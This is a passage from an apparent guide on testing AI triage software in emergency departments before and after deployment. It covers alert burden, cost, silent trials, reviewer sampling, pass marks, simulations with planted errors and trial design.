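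A disagreement alert cannot catch an error that the nurse and the software both make. In KATE's test, the panel put 145 patients at level 2. Nurses assigned a less urgent level to 84 of them, and KATE did so for 29. If all 29 were among the 84, an alert at the boundary between levels 2 and 3 would have flagged 55 of the nurses' errors, and the other 29 patients would have gone to the waiting room without an alert.

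A reasonable setting would interrupt the nurse only when the nurse and the AI disagree between levels 1 and 2 or across the 2/3 boundary. Other disagreements would appear in the record without requiring a response. The nurse would still answer decision points A and B for every patient, since this is the only protection against errors the nurse and the AI share.

### Interruptions and alert fatigue

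An alert takes attention as well as time, and triage nurses have little of either to spare. In the triage interviews that Johnson and colleagues observed, nurses stopped the assessment to deal with the interrupter 67% of the time. When interruptions occurred, handling them took 17% of the triage time, or about 27 seconds of a 2.6-minute triage. A single 45-second disagreement would be a fairly long interruption by comparison.

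The nurse then has to resume the interrupted task. *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, a systematic review, links interruptions to delays in triage and to difficulty returning to the original task. This is a particular concern with KATE because its message comes after the nurse has assigned a level. If the message appears while the patient is still at the desk, the nurse can ask another question. If it appears a few minutes later, the nurse has to leave the next patient, remember the previous one and perhaps find them in the waiting room.

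Some interruptions are useful, such as when Johnson and colleagues saw staff come in during triage to record an electrocardiogram, which sped up care. A correct alert about a high-risk patient is also a useful interruption, so a department should count how many alerts led to a better triage level as well as how many appeared.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts after too many false or trivial ones. Aqtam and colleagues cite false-alarm rates of 72% to 99% for patient monitors, the nearest comparison in their review. Those rates do not apply to triage software, because a monitor can sound whenever a sensor slips, whereas KATE compares two levels for one patient. They do show that hospitals continue to use equipment even when most of its alarms are false. KATE's sepsis alerts also add to the alert load, and the disagreement calculation leaves them out.

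### What nurses say about the workload

For *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, researchers interviewed 18 triage nurses at two Shanghai hospitals in late 2025. Ten of the nurses had used an AI triage system. One said that the system quickly matched patients to the triage criteria and shortened the time needed to decide. Another said that pop-up windows kept appearing while they entered a patient's information, and that by the end "there were already five or six patients queuing up behind."

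Other complaints were mainly about the software's speed and its connection to other systems, not the quality of its suggestions. One nurse feared that the system would lag at peak hours and lose what had been typed, so the nurse would have to redo the triage by hand. Another wanted it to share data with the hospital's other software so that nobody had to enter the main complaint twice. A buyer can test for both problems on a busy evening without measuring clinical accuracy.

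Nurses who had used such a system said they could change the level it suggested, but had no clear rule on the limits of this authority. The researchers argue that experienced nurses may hesitate to change a level because they fear a dispute afterward. If so, a written policy giving nurses the final decision would save time as well as protect patients.

These interviews cannot show whether the savings outweigh the extra work. Head nurses helped recruit the participants, and one of the two hospitals had already adopted a system, so some nurses may have been reluctant to criticize it. The survey *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* also recorded opinions rather than time spent. It found that nurses' attitudes depended more on how well the system fitted their daily work than on clear explanations or freedom to question the software without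 blame.

### Patient flow and the price of the software

Faster triage does not necessarily shorten a patient's visit. At the hospital Villa and colleagues studied, triage took half as long as before, but the total stay was about the same. Ontario introduced a rule-based electronic tool for the Canadian triage scale in 115 emergency departments. In *Evaluation of the Implementation of a Real Time Electronic Triage Decision-Support Tool*, McLeod (2020) found low-quality evidence that the tool had little or no effect on how long patients waited for a physician or how many left without being seen.

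If TriageGO shortened stays, it probably did so by changing patients' triage levels, because patients at levels 4 and 5 can use the fast track. Levin and colleagues estimated what the change was worth to the three departments in the before-and-after study. Visits rose 9.6%, the adjusted median stay fell by about 15.6 minutes, and revenue over 180 days grew from $138.3 million to $153.7 million. They measured revenue but estimated costs from an assumed profit margin of 5.8%.

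The result depends almost entirely on how the cost of an extra patient is counted. An average visit brought in $1,698 and cost about $1,600. From the hospital's point of view, most of that cost is for staff, rooms and equipment it has to pay for with or without the extra patient, and only the 20% for supplies and drugs rises with each visit. The other method, common in public policy, counts the full average cost for every visit.

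| How costs are counted | Cost of one extra visit | Left over from revenue | Break-even price per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only supplies and drugs rise | $320 | $1,378 | $66.02 |
| Every visit costs the average | $1,600 | $98 | $4.69 |

The break-even price is the most a hospital could pay for the software, per visit, without losing money. The calculation assumes that a 5% gain in efficiency lets the hospital see 5% more patients. Every 100 visits then become 105, and the surplus from the extra five must cover the cost of the software for all 105. The break-even price is about $66 with the hospital's method (5 × $1,378 ÷ 105) and just under $5 with the average-cost method (5 × $98 ÷ 105).

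For a buyer, $66 is an optimistic ceiling. By the same arithmetic, a tool that increased patient numbers by only 1% would break even at about $14. With no increase, it would break even at $8, but only if the hospital actually cut its spending on overtime and agency staff by 5%. On the average-cost method, a tool that brings no extra patients loses money at any price. TriageGO also may not have caused all of the 9.6% increase in visits.

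The manufacturer's parent company paid for the analysis, and Levin and three of the seven coauthors work or have worked for its subsidiaries. The team has published the model as a spreadsheet, so a hospital can substitute its own assumptions.

The analysis did not measure how long verification takes, and it treats the existing staff as a fixed cost. Levin and colleagues write that the departments handled the extra visits without more staff, but every extra patient needs triage. In a department with 200 visits a day, 9.6% more patients means 19 more triages, or about 50 minutes of work at 2.6 minutes each. Ontario also required two hours of training for every triage nurse, according to McLeod, which would be 120 paid hours for a department with 60 of them.

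Checking costs very little in wages. If a nurse spends 45 seconds on each disagreement with the AI, checking adds an average of 7 to 29 seconds per patient. At an assumed nurse cost of $60 an hour, that is 12 to 48 cents a visit. The delay matters more. A nurse who takes 2.6 minutes per patient can triage 23 patients an hour, and the added time would reduce that to between 19 and 22. In a busy hour, this leaves more patients waiting without a triage level, and one of them may be high-risk.

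## Testing the software on the department's own patients

KATE's published results are compatible with anything from 32 to 129 disagreements a day in a department with 200 visits, which is too wide a range to plan for. Its accuracy in a new department is uncertain too. In the 2020 test, according to Ivanov and colleagues, KATE matched the panel's level for 79.9% of patients at a community hospital in the western US but only 71.7% at a trauma center in the Midwest, although it had learned from both hospitals' records. A department that supplied no training data could easily get a worse result, so it should test the software on its own patients before any nurse sees a suggestion. The test has five steps:

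1. Fix the version and the intended use, and set the pass marks.
2. Replay past visits, giving the software only what staff knew at triage.
3. Run a silent test on live arrivals.
4. Have blinded reviewers assign the correct level to a random sample.
5. Compare the suggested levels with what later happened to the patients.

The hospital should run the test itself or hire someone with no stake in the product. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 131 studies of software that analyzes eye images, and only 38% of them were independent of the manufacturer.

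### Fixing the version and the intended use

A test result applies only to the setup that was tested. The department should record the software version, the data fields it reads, its thresholds and when it produces a suggestion. For a language model, the department should also record the exact model and prompt. Only 27% of the eye-imaging studies reported even the version they had tested. The vendor should agree not to change this setup until the test is over. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* advises laboratories to consider repeating their validation after any change to the model, its instructions or its interface, and the same advice makes sense at triage.

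The intended use can be one sentence, such as "suggests an ESI level for patients aged one year and over, once the nurse has entered the main complaint and a full set of vital signs." That sentence determines which patients to include in the test. An eight-month-old would be excluded, but the department should still count how many excluded patients arrive.

The sentence also has to name the scale. If the scale is TriageGO's own, a review based on the ESI can still find high-risk patients whom the tool puts at level 3 or a less urgent level, but the comparison with outcomes matters more.

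### Replaying past visits

A replay takes little work, and a year of records covers every season and a fair number of rare emergencies. The main danger is that the records may include information added after triage. For example, by the time the hospital exports the record of the 82-year-old man with a cough and fever, his list of medical problems may include sepsis because a ward doctor added it the next day. Software that reads the list would suggest level 2 and appear more accurate than it really is.

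To test the software on past visits, the department needs each record entry as it stood when the nurse assigned the triage level. It may have to reconstruct these entries from the record's change log. Problem lists, repeat vital signs and notes finished after the patient has moved are the most likely to contain information added after triage. Staff may also reword the main complaint once they know the diagnosis. If the live software will not receive the nurse's level, the test must also leave it out.

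The department should test the software on visits that were not used to train it. The manufacturer of TriageGO, for example, trains the tool separately for each hospital, so a department should test it only on recorded visits from after the training period.

### Running the software silently

In a silent test, the software makes suggestions for live patients, but the staff treating them cannot see those suggestions. This can reveal failures that tests on past data miss. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) found such failures in a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery.

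On past images, the model's area under the curve was 0.90. This is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On 523 new kidney scans, it fell to 0.50, and the model flagged every scan. The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected barely helped. The main cause was the file format, which had been JPEG for the old images and was PNG for the new ones. Converting the new images raised the figure to 0.85, and after retraining the model reached 0.91 in a second silent test on later patients.

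At triage, the equivalent might be a thermometer that sends Fahrenheit readings to software that uses Celsius, or a new form that stores the pain score in a different field.

*Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists what a silent test adds to a test on past records: whether the inputs arrive reliably, whether more of them are missing in real time, and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the software impractical. The department should record the time of every suggestion, the inputs behind it and the nurse's own level. A suggestion that arrives after the nurse has finished triage should count as missing. These records also show how many times per day the software and the nurses actually disagree. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* counts alert frequency among the core evidence a silent test should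 produce.

Before the test begins, the department has to decide what should happen if the software suggests level 2 for someone whom the nurse has sent to the waiting room at level 3. Acting on the suggestion would end the blinding and change the outcomes the department is trying to measure, and nobody yet knows whether the suggestions are reliable. But if a staff member sees a suggestion that looks right, doing nothing would be hard to defend. The simplest solution is for a separate team to open the log only after the patients have left, as long as the hospital's ethics or safety committee agrees.

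Hospitals have little official guidance on such testing. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025 and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most reported technical measures such as the area under the curve, and far fewer checked the software's output against the clinical facts on site. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) introduced a research collaboration called CANAIRI in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*. The collaboration is now developing guidance, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

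### Establishing the correct levels

The department next draws a random sample of visits from the silent test and asks trained reviewers to assign a level to each. The procedure from KATE's test is a sound one to copy. Three clinicians judged each record separately, then discussed any disagreement. The reviewers should not know the nurse's level, the suggested level or what happened to the patient later. At least one of them should be an experienced triage nurse.

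Reviewers will be unable to settle the correct triage level for some records, and the department should report those records rather than drop them without saying so. In KATE's test, the reviewers removed 71 of the 800 records drawn. Of these, 19 had no reviewer consensus, 31 had too little information, and 21 had missing, conflicting or impossible entries. KATE's triage level was correct for 553 of the remaining 729, or 75.9%. Counting all 71 removed records as wrong would lower its accuracy to 69.1%, and counting them all as correct would raise it to 78.0%. That range is a fairer description of how KATE would perform on all arriving patients than the single figure of 75.9%.

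The department also needs to compare the suggested levels with the care that followed. The rules that Sax and colleagues wrote for this are a good starting point because they use treatments and times that most electronic records contain. Another hospital should expect to do some work before the rules run properly, since the researchers read more than 400 charts while correcting them. The rules cover only adults, and the researchers left out patients who went home before a clinician saw them. A department should include these patients and check whether they came back, because they may have left over a wait caused by a wrong level.

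The two standards will disagree about some patients. Of the 86 patients in KATE's test whom the hospitals admitted, the panel put 53 at level 1 or 2, KATE 52 and the nurses 31. Triage that matched the panel exactly would have left 33 of them at a less urgent level, so admission alone is weak evidence of undertriage. The most informative charts are those of patients whom both the panel and the software put at level 3 but who soon needed lifesaving treatment. Reviewers should read each of these in full, since some will contain a warning sign that nobody entered where the software could use it.

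### What to report

The basic result is a table comparing suggested levels with correct levels. Ivanov and colleagues rechecked 19,652 records while training KATE and published such a table for the nurses' levels in those records. The figures in bold show where the nurses' levels were correct.

| Nurse's level | Correct level 1 | Correct level 2 | Correct level 3 | Correct level 4 | Correct level 5 |
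|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **117** | 68 | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 553 | **1,484** | 484 | 73 | 30 |
| 3 | 122 | 4,991 | **4,124** | 700 | 573 |
| 4 | 8 | 412 | 715 | **1,856** | 2,705 |
| 5 | 0 | 30 | 28 | 163 | **389** |

The column for correct level 2 shows that nurses chose a less urgent level for 5,433 of 6,985 patients, including 442 they assigned to level 4 or 5. Errors of two or more levels made up 6.6% of all records. A single accuracy figure would not show the direction or size of these errors.

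There is no such table for KATE itself. From the totals in the paper, one can work out that at least 11 of its 729 suggestions were two or more levels off. It is impossible to tell whether any of the 29 level 2 patients it missed were among them. A buyer should ask Mednition for the full table, and should produce one from the department's own test along with the following:

- undertriage at level 1 and at level 2, each with the number of patients behind it
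- errors of two or more levels, in each direction
- arrivals for whom the software gave no suggestion, a late one or an unusable one
- calibration, if the tool predicts outcomes
- all of these results by age, language, ethnicity and main complaint

**Missing suggestions.** The test should count every arrival, including patients for whom the software suggests no level. KATE's developers discarded 19,123 of 166,175 visits before building it because the patient was an infant or the record was incomplete. A department with 200 daily arrivals and the same share of such visits would see 23 patients a day from outside the group on which KATE was developed and tested.

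A tool is well calibrated if the risks it predicts match how often the outcome occurs. For example, if it gives 500 patients a risk of needing critical care close to 5%, about 25 of them should need it. If 50 do, their risk is twice what the tool predicted, and a threshold meant to put everyone above 5% at level 2 is leaving patients with nearly a 10% risk at level 3. To check this, the department needs the predicted probabilities as well as the levels, so it should ask for access to them in the contract.

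KATE was right about 85.5% of adults whose correct level was 2, but only four of the 14 children at that level. The sample of children was very small, and the nurses were also right about only four. Still, a department that sees many children would want separate results for them, because the overall figure of 80% doesn't show this difference.

### Figures that can make poor software look good

A tool that does well on the most common triage level will have high overall accuracy, even if it misses the most urgent patients. Software that suggested level 3 for everyone would have matched the nurse's level in 61% of visits at the hospitals that Sax and colleagues studied, but it would have missed every patient at level 1 or 2. The best language model in the Greek comparison matched the physicians at about the same 61% rate.

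Scoring a tool on its agreement with past nurses also gives it credit for repeating their mistakes. A tool that perfectly copied the nurses in KATE's random sample would score 100% for agreement but undertriage 84 of the 145 patients at level 2.

The area under the curve avoids both problems but measures only how well a tool ranks patients. If a programming error halved every predicted risk, the ranking would stay the same, and so would the area under the curve, but many patients would fall below the threshold for level 2. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise an excellent area under the curve for software that a department could not safely use.

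### What published studies leave out

These gaps are common in the research. In a systematic review published in October 2026, Ashour, El-Banna and their coauthors assessed 14 studies of prediction models for bias. They rated six as high risk, seven as unclear and one as low. The choice of patients and inputs was generally sound, and the weaknesses were mostly in the analysis. Many studies neither reported calibration properly nor tested the model at an outside hospital.

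Outside testing matters because performance varies from place to place. The reviewers' pooled area under the curve for critical illness in adults was 0.87, but they would expect a figure between 0.80 and 0.92 in a new setting. Kwong and colleagues mention a worse case, the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals adopted before an outside evaluation found that it ranked patients and estimated their risk poorly.

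The review also contains a projection that vendors are likely to quote. Per 10,000 visits, AI-assisted triage might miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients and escalate 45 to 120 more patients unnecessarily. Nobody observed these numbers. The reviewers calculated them from each study's results at a given threshold, using the formula

fewer missed patients = 10,000 × share critically ill × gain in sensitivity,

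where sensitivity is the share of critically ill patients whom the tool flags. If a study did not report how many patients were critically ill, the reviewers typically assumed 5% to 10%. With 5%, a reduction of 12 to 38 means that the tool flags an extra 2.4 to 7.6 of every 100 critically ill patients. But at the 21 Californian hospitals, only about 1.3% of emergency visits led to intensive care. If that were the share of critically ill patients, the same gain would mean only about 3 to 10 fewer missed patients per 10,000 visits. A department should put its own numbers into the formula before it believes anyone's projection.

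Current reporting guidelines can help a buyer read a vendor's study. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out what researchers should report about a clinical prediction model, whether it uses traditional statistics or machine learning, so it suits a study of a tool that predicts outcomes. STARD-AI, from 2025, covers studies of diagnostic accuracy and suits a comparison of the software's suggested levels with a panel's, although *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* notes that STARD-AI's length may put people off.

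PROBAST+AI, also from 2025, is the current tool for judging bias. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*. The questions cover the patients, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis. For example, they check whether the inputs would be available when the model is used and whether the sample was large enough, according to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*. A hospital can ask the vendor for a completed TRIPOD+AI checklist and have its own analyst answer the 18 PROBAST+AI evaluation questions. A complete checklist makes a study easier to judge but doesn't mean the results were good.

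### How many visits to review

The number of reviews depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a rate *p* and a margin of error *d*, at the usual 95% confidence level, the number of patients needed is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*².

Suppose the department expects the software to undertriage 20% of level 2 patients, as KATE did, and wants to know the true figure within 3 percentage points. Then *n* is 3.84 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.0009, or about 683. These must all be patients whose correct level is 2. If a fifth of arrivals are level 2, reviewers have to read about 3,400 random visits to find them. Three reviewers spending two minutes each per record would need about 340 hours in total.

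A margin of 5 points requires only 246 level 2 patients, or about 1,230 visits, which may be more realistic for a small department. KATE's test included 145 level 2 patients, so the true figure behind its reported 20% could be anywhere from about 13% to 26%.

Level 1 is much harder to test because it is rare. Nurses assigned it in 0.6% of the visits that Sax and colleagues studied, and the panel in the test of KATE found a similar share. At that rate, a department that sees 200 patients a day would need about 80 days, or 16,000 visits, to find 100 level 1 patients. If the software missed none of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%.

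The same arithmetic limits what a department can learn about smaller groups. In 8.4% of the Californian visits, the patient's main language was not English. If a department had the same share among 3,400 visits, and a fifth of those patients were level 2, it would have only about 57 level 2 patients whose main language was not English. The margin of error for them would be about 10 percentage points.

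### Reviewing more of the rare cases

If the department samples patients at random, reviewers will spend most of their time on patients at levels 3 and 4. The department can instead review a larger share of the patients who are likely to be level 1 or 2, provided it corrects for the uneven sampling afterward. It doesn't know the correct levels in advance, so it has to group patients by information already in the log, such as the level the nurse assigned and the level the software suggested.

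In this invented example, a silent test covers 10,000 visits and reviewers read 1,000 of them.

| | Nurse or software chose level 1 or 2 | Both chose level 3, 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 2,400 | 7,600 |
| Reviewed | 600 | 400 |
| Visits that each review represents | 4 | 19 |
| Correct level 2 patients found | 480 | 8 |
| Of these, undertriaged by the software | 60 | 8 |

Each reviewed patient in the first group represents four visits and each in the second represents 19, so the counts have to be weighted. The weighted total of level 2 patients is 480 × 4 + 8 × 19 = 2,072, and the weighted number of undertriaged patients is 60 × 4 + 8 × 19 = 392, which gives an estimated undertriage rate of 18.9%. Without the weights, the rate would be 68 out of 488, or 13.9%, and the department would think its software was considerably safer than it is.

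This saving makes the result depend heavily on a few patients. If the reviewers had found four level 2 patients in the second group instead of eight, the estimate would have been 15.8%, and with 12 it would have been 21.8%. The second group therefore needs a large sample, even though nearly everyone in it will have been triaged correctly. A statistician should calculate the margin of error, because the simple formula no longer applies.

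For level 1, reviewers could read the records of all patients whom the nurse or the software put at that level, all patients who received lifesaving treatment within an hour of arrival, and a weighted sample of the rest. Reviewers can best do this during the replay, because several years of records may be available at once.

### The trap of reviewing only disagreements

Reviewing only the patients on whom the nurse and the software disagree would save even more time, but it would miss every error they share. Weighting can't correct for this, because nobody would have sampled the patients on whom they agree.

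Suppose the nurse and the software are both right about 550 of 1,000 patients. The software alone is right about 200 and the nurse alone about 50. They make the same mistake with 120 patients and different mistakes with the other 80. The software's accuracy is then 75% and the nurse's 60%. Reviewers who read only the 330 disagreements will find the software right in 61% of them and the nurse in 15%. If the department assumes every agreed level is correct, it will calculate an accuracy of 87% for the software and 72% for the nurse. Neither pair of figures matches the true accuracy, and the reviewers never see the 120 shared errors.

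The same distortion appears in real data from KATE, where all 19,652 rechecked records were cases in which a nurse and an early version of KATE disagreed. The nurses were right about 40.6% of these patients, compared with 59.8% in the random sample, and undertriaged 78% of the level 2 patients, compared with 58%. KATE also looks worse on these records. It was wrong whenever the nurse was right, so it could have been right about at most 59.4% of the patients, while a version trained without the corrected levels scored 71.1% on the random sample.

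### Setting the pass marks

The department has to set its passing thresholds before anyone sees the results, because almost any result can seem acceptable to people who have spent months on a project. For Kwong and colleagues' kidney model, clinical experts set a target of 90% sensitivity in advance because a missed obstruction would be especially harmful.

The marks below are only examples, because there is no standard set. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* found that practical standards for choosing measures and deciding when to act are incomplete, even for the monitoring of software already in use.

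| Measure | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|
| Undertriage of level 2 patients | Below 20%, including the margin of error, and below the nurses' own rate |
| Level 1 patients given level 3, 4 or 5 | None among at least 100 |
| Arrivals with no usable suggestion in time | Below 2% |
| Undertriage in any one group of patients | No more than 10 percentage points above the rest |
| Disagreements between level 1 or 2 and a less urgent level | No more than 30 a day |

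Including the margin of error makes the first mark much stricter. If the software undertriaged exactly 20% of 683 level 2 patients in the test, its true rate could be as high as 23%. To show that its true rate is below 20%, it would have to undertriage no more than about 17% of them.

The comparison with nurses matters because the alternative to the software is the department's current triage. If the same reviewers find that nurses undertriage 50% of level 2 patients and the software 25%, a department with a fixed limit of 20% would reject a tool that could help. If the nurses undertriage only 15%, a tool that meets the limit could still make triage worse. The department can measure the nurses' rate from the same reviews with almost no extra work.

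If the software misses a mark, the vendor may offer to adjust a threshold or retrain the model. That may well solve the problem, but the department can't use the original patients to check, because the vendor will have adjusted the software to fit them. The new version needs its own silent test on new arrivals, with the same marks.

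## Testing nurses with the software, then launching and monitoring it

Software that meets every pass mark in a silent test can still fail once nurses see its suggestions. They may ignore correct suggestions, accept wrong ones, or lose so much time to alerts that the queue grows. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 did well alone but barely improved physicians' scores. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with GPT-4 averaged 519 seconds per case and those without it averaged 565, a difference that could be due to chance. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that a result like this may mean the software gives useful advice in an unhelpful way.

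A department therefore has to test nurses and software together. It can start with simulated patients, move to a small pilot, and then run a comparison large enough to show whether triage improved.

### A simulation with planted errors

In a simulation, the department knows each patient's correct level and can plant wrong suggestions without endangering anyone. It can use ready-made cases. In *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool* (2015), Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues had nurses at four Swiss hospitals assign levels to 30 teaching cases from the version 4 handbook. A department using these should check the answers against the fifth edition and bear in mind that some nurses will remember the cases from training.

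The silent test is a better source of planted errors. It provides real patients for whom blinded reviewers agreed on a triage level and the software suggested a different one. These errors are more realistic than ones a researcher would invent.

In this example, 30 nurses triage 24 cases each. The cases form six groups of four. Each nurse sees two groups without suggestions, three with correct suggestions and one with wrong suggestions. Six versions of the test rotate the groups through these three conditions, so every case appears in each condition and a difficult case can't distort the comparison.

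| Suggestion shown | Cases per nurse | Total for 30 nurses | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 240 | The nurses' own accuracy and speed |
| Correct | 12 | 360 | Wrongful overrides |
| Not urgent enough | 2 | 60 | Rescues from undertriage |
| Too urgent | 2 | 60 | Rescues from overtriage |

A quarter of the suggestions are wrong, about the same as KATE's error rate in its 2020 test. The trauma experiment in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* used the same proportion, because too many errors would have made participants distrust the system and too few would have revealed little about overreliance. The researchers told participants that the system could make mistakes but not how often, which is sensible here too.

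The cases should appear in random order so nobody can guess where the errors are. According to its registry entry on MedPath, the physicians' trial in Pakistan did this, and the reviewers who scored the answers did not know which advice each physician had received.

The display should work as it will on a real shift. A simulated KATE, for example, should send an alert only when its planted level differs from the nurse's.

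Written cases make triage too easy. They give the nurse preselected information that nurses have to gather themselves in practice, as Sibilio, Van Grootven and colleagues observe in *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*. It is better to have a colleague play the patient and mention details such as chemotherapy only if asked. Interruptions also matter. The protocol for *Effects of environmental distractors on nurse emergency triage accuracy* describes a computer game in which 80 nurses triage 20 cases within two hours, some of them with noise, interruptions or both.

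The department should record the nurse's first level, the final level and the time of each. In the trauma experiment, participants made about half of their initial decisions before hearing the findings of the physical examination, and they changed only 11% of their answers. Without these times, a department could think a nurse had weighed the suggestion and rejected it when the nurse had already decided.

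### Reading the results

Suppose the nurses correct 27 of the 60 suggestions that are not urgent enough (45%) and 42 of the 60 that are too urgent (70%), but wrongly override 36 of the 360 correct suggestions (10%). The overall rescue rate is then 57.5%, which is 5.75 times the rate of wrongful overrides and well above the 3.15 times needed with software as accurate as KATE.

Comparing nurses' accuracy with and without suggestions reveals a problem that this ratio doesn't show. Suppose that, without suggestions, nurses choose the right level for 60% of the cases in which the planted error is not urgent enough and 75% of the cases in which it is too urgent. Suggestions that are not urgent enough then lower their accuracy by 15 percentage points, while those that are too urgent lower it by only 5, so the software is drawing nurses toward the more dangerous mistake.

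The measured drop was 15 points, but with so few cases the true drop could be anywhere from about zero to 30. The department would need to test more nurses or run a second session to be sure. It can't use these results to judge individual nurses, because each saw only four wrong suggestions.

Results by experience are worth reporting even if they are imprecise. In the mammography experiment, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the accuracy of each group of radiologists:

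| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so a test without planted errors would not have shown the difference. If triage nurses show a similar pattern, a department could have new nurses work without the software until they can triage reliably on their own.

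Nurses will probably look more careful in the simulation than they are on a shift, because they know they are being tested and they see high-risk patients with a wrong suggestion far more often than usual. The software missed a level 2 patient in about one of every 25 visits in KATE's test, while a nurse in this simulation sees such an error in one of every eight suggestions.

### How reliance changes with use

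A one-day simulation measures how nurses respond to software they hardly know. With more use, nurses may gradually stop checking its suggestions, grow tired of alerts and ignore them, or learn when the software is reliable. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

They separate the effect into parts. The immediate effect is the change in results when someone uses the software for the first time. The habituation effect is the further change that comes from repeated use. Together they make up the total effect:

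total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect.

For example, nurses who have never used the software might triage 60% of patients correctly, nurses using it for the first time 70%, and nurses who have used it for months 64%. The immediate effect is then +10 percentage points, the habituation effect is −6 and the total effect is +4. A department that tested only first-time users would expect more than twice the benefit it eventually got.

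Nurses get little chance to correct these habits at triage. A nurse can often see at once that a suggestion is too urgent, because the patient looks well. If the suggestion isn't urgent enough, the patient may deteriorate hours later in someone else's care, and the triage nurse may never hear about it. Nurses may therefore learn to distrust the software's more urgent suggestions while continuing to trust the less urgent ones.

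Nobody has established how long triage nurses' habits take to settle, but a month is probably too short. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* describes a pilot that safely introduced a system called SHAKED in one emergency department, but clinicians used it less and less over four weeks. A department could reasonably repeat the simulation with new cases after three months and continue the live comparison for at least six, reporting each month separately.

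### A limited pilot

The first live stage should be small enough to watch closely. One triage desk could use the software on weekday day shifts for four weeks, with about eight nurses who have completed the simulation and practiced overriding the software's suggestions. A second experienced nurse could look at every patient assigned level 3, 4 or 5 before the patient goes to the waiting room. This is expensive, but it protects patients while the department still knows little about how its nurses use the tool.

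The main guideline for reporting such pilots is DECIDE-AI, published by Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) as *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. It has 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI. It treats the users as participants in the study, because their experience affects the results. For a triage pilot, this means reporting who the nurses were, how they were trained, why they departed from the software's suggestions and how their performance changed with practice.

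A comparison group is optional in the pilot, since a small pilot can rarely show whether the software improves care. The department may also change the software during the pilot, for example by rewording a confusing alert, if it does so safely and reports each change. The version should then stay fixed throughout the larger comparison.

A vendor may advertise that a pilot followed the DECIDE-AI guideline. The SHAKED pilot, for example, was a "DECIDE-AI stage 1 evaluation", according to its abstract. Vasey and colleagues, who wrote the guideline, warn that following it does not show that a study was well conducted.

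For larger trials, researchers should follow SPIRIT-AI when they write the protocol and CONSORT-AI when they report results. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the general CONSORT checklist for randomized trials, including the software version, how researchers handled missing or poor-quality inputs, how the output contributed to decisions, and what errors the software made. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) and the *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* (2025) have replaced the older checklists that the AI guidelines extend, so a new trial should use the current general checklist along with the AI items.

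### Choosing what to randomize

A before-and-after study can't separate the software's effect from those of the season or a change in staffing, as the TriageGO results showed. Random allocation makes it possible to separate them, but the department has to decide whether to randomize patients, nurses, shifts or whole departments.

Randomizing by patient is the easiest to arrange, but the same nurse then works both with and without suggestions all day, and habits formed with one patient carry over to the next. Suppose software is right on 75% of yes-or-no decisions, and seeing its advice for every patient would eventually make clinicians 20 points more likely to follow it. If a coin toss determines whether the advice appears, clinicians see it half the time and might develop only half the habit, or 10 points. Following the advice the other 10 points more often would add 7.5 correct answers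 per 100 decisions where the software was right and remove 2.5 where it was wrong, so the trial would understate the software's effect on accuracy by 5 points. If clinicians were instead growing tired of the advice, the trial would overstate the benefit.

Randomizing nurses keeps each nurse's habits consistent, but nurses talk to one another and their patients compete for the same beds. If nurses with the software assign level 2 more often, other nurses' patients will wait longer, and the software will look better than it is.

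A single department can instead alternate four-week blocks with and without suggestions, in random order. This is better than randomizing individual shifts because nurses have time to adjust to each arrangement, although some habits will still carry over. *TRIADE*, a planned French trial, will have two hospitals use ordinary triage in one period and AI suggestions in another, with nurses making the final decision. The researchers, who are still waiting for funding, hope to raise agreement between the nurse's level and the final medical evaluation from 68% to 76% among about 2,000 adults.

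A hospital group can introduce the software in its departments at different times, as in the trial planned at Kaiser Permanente. Wang and Baiocchi propose also withdrawing it from some users at staggered times, to measure how well they work without it once they are used to it. In their simulations of growing automation bias, this design needed at least 175 users to estimate the average effect more accurately than randomizing each decision did, and thousands if the bias was weak.

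The number of patients to review is more manageable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in level 2 undertriage from 50% to 40%, a department needs about 384 level 2 patients in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384.

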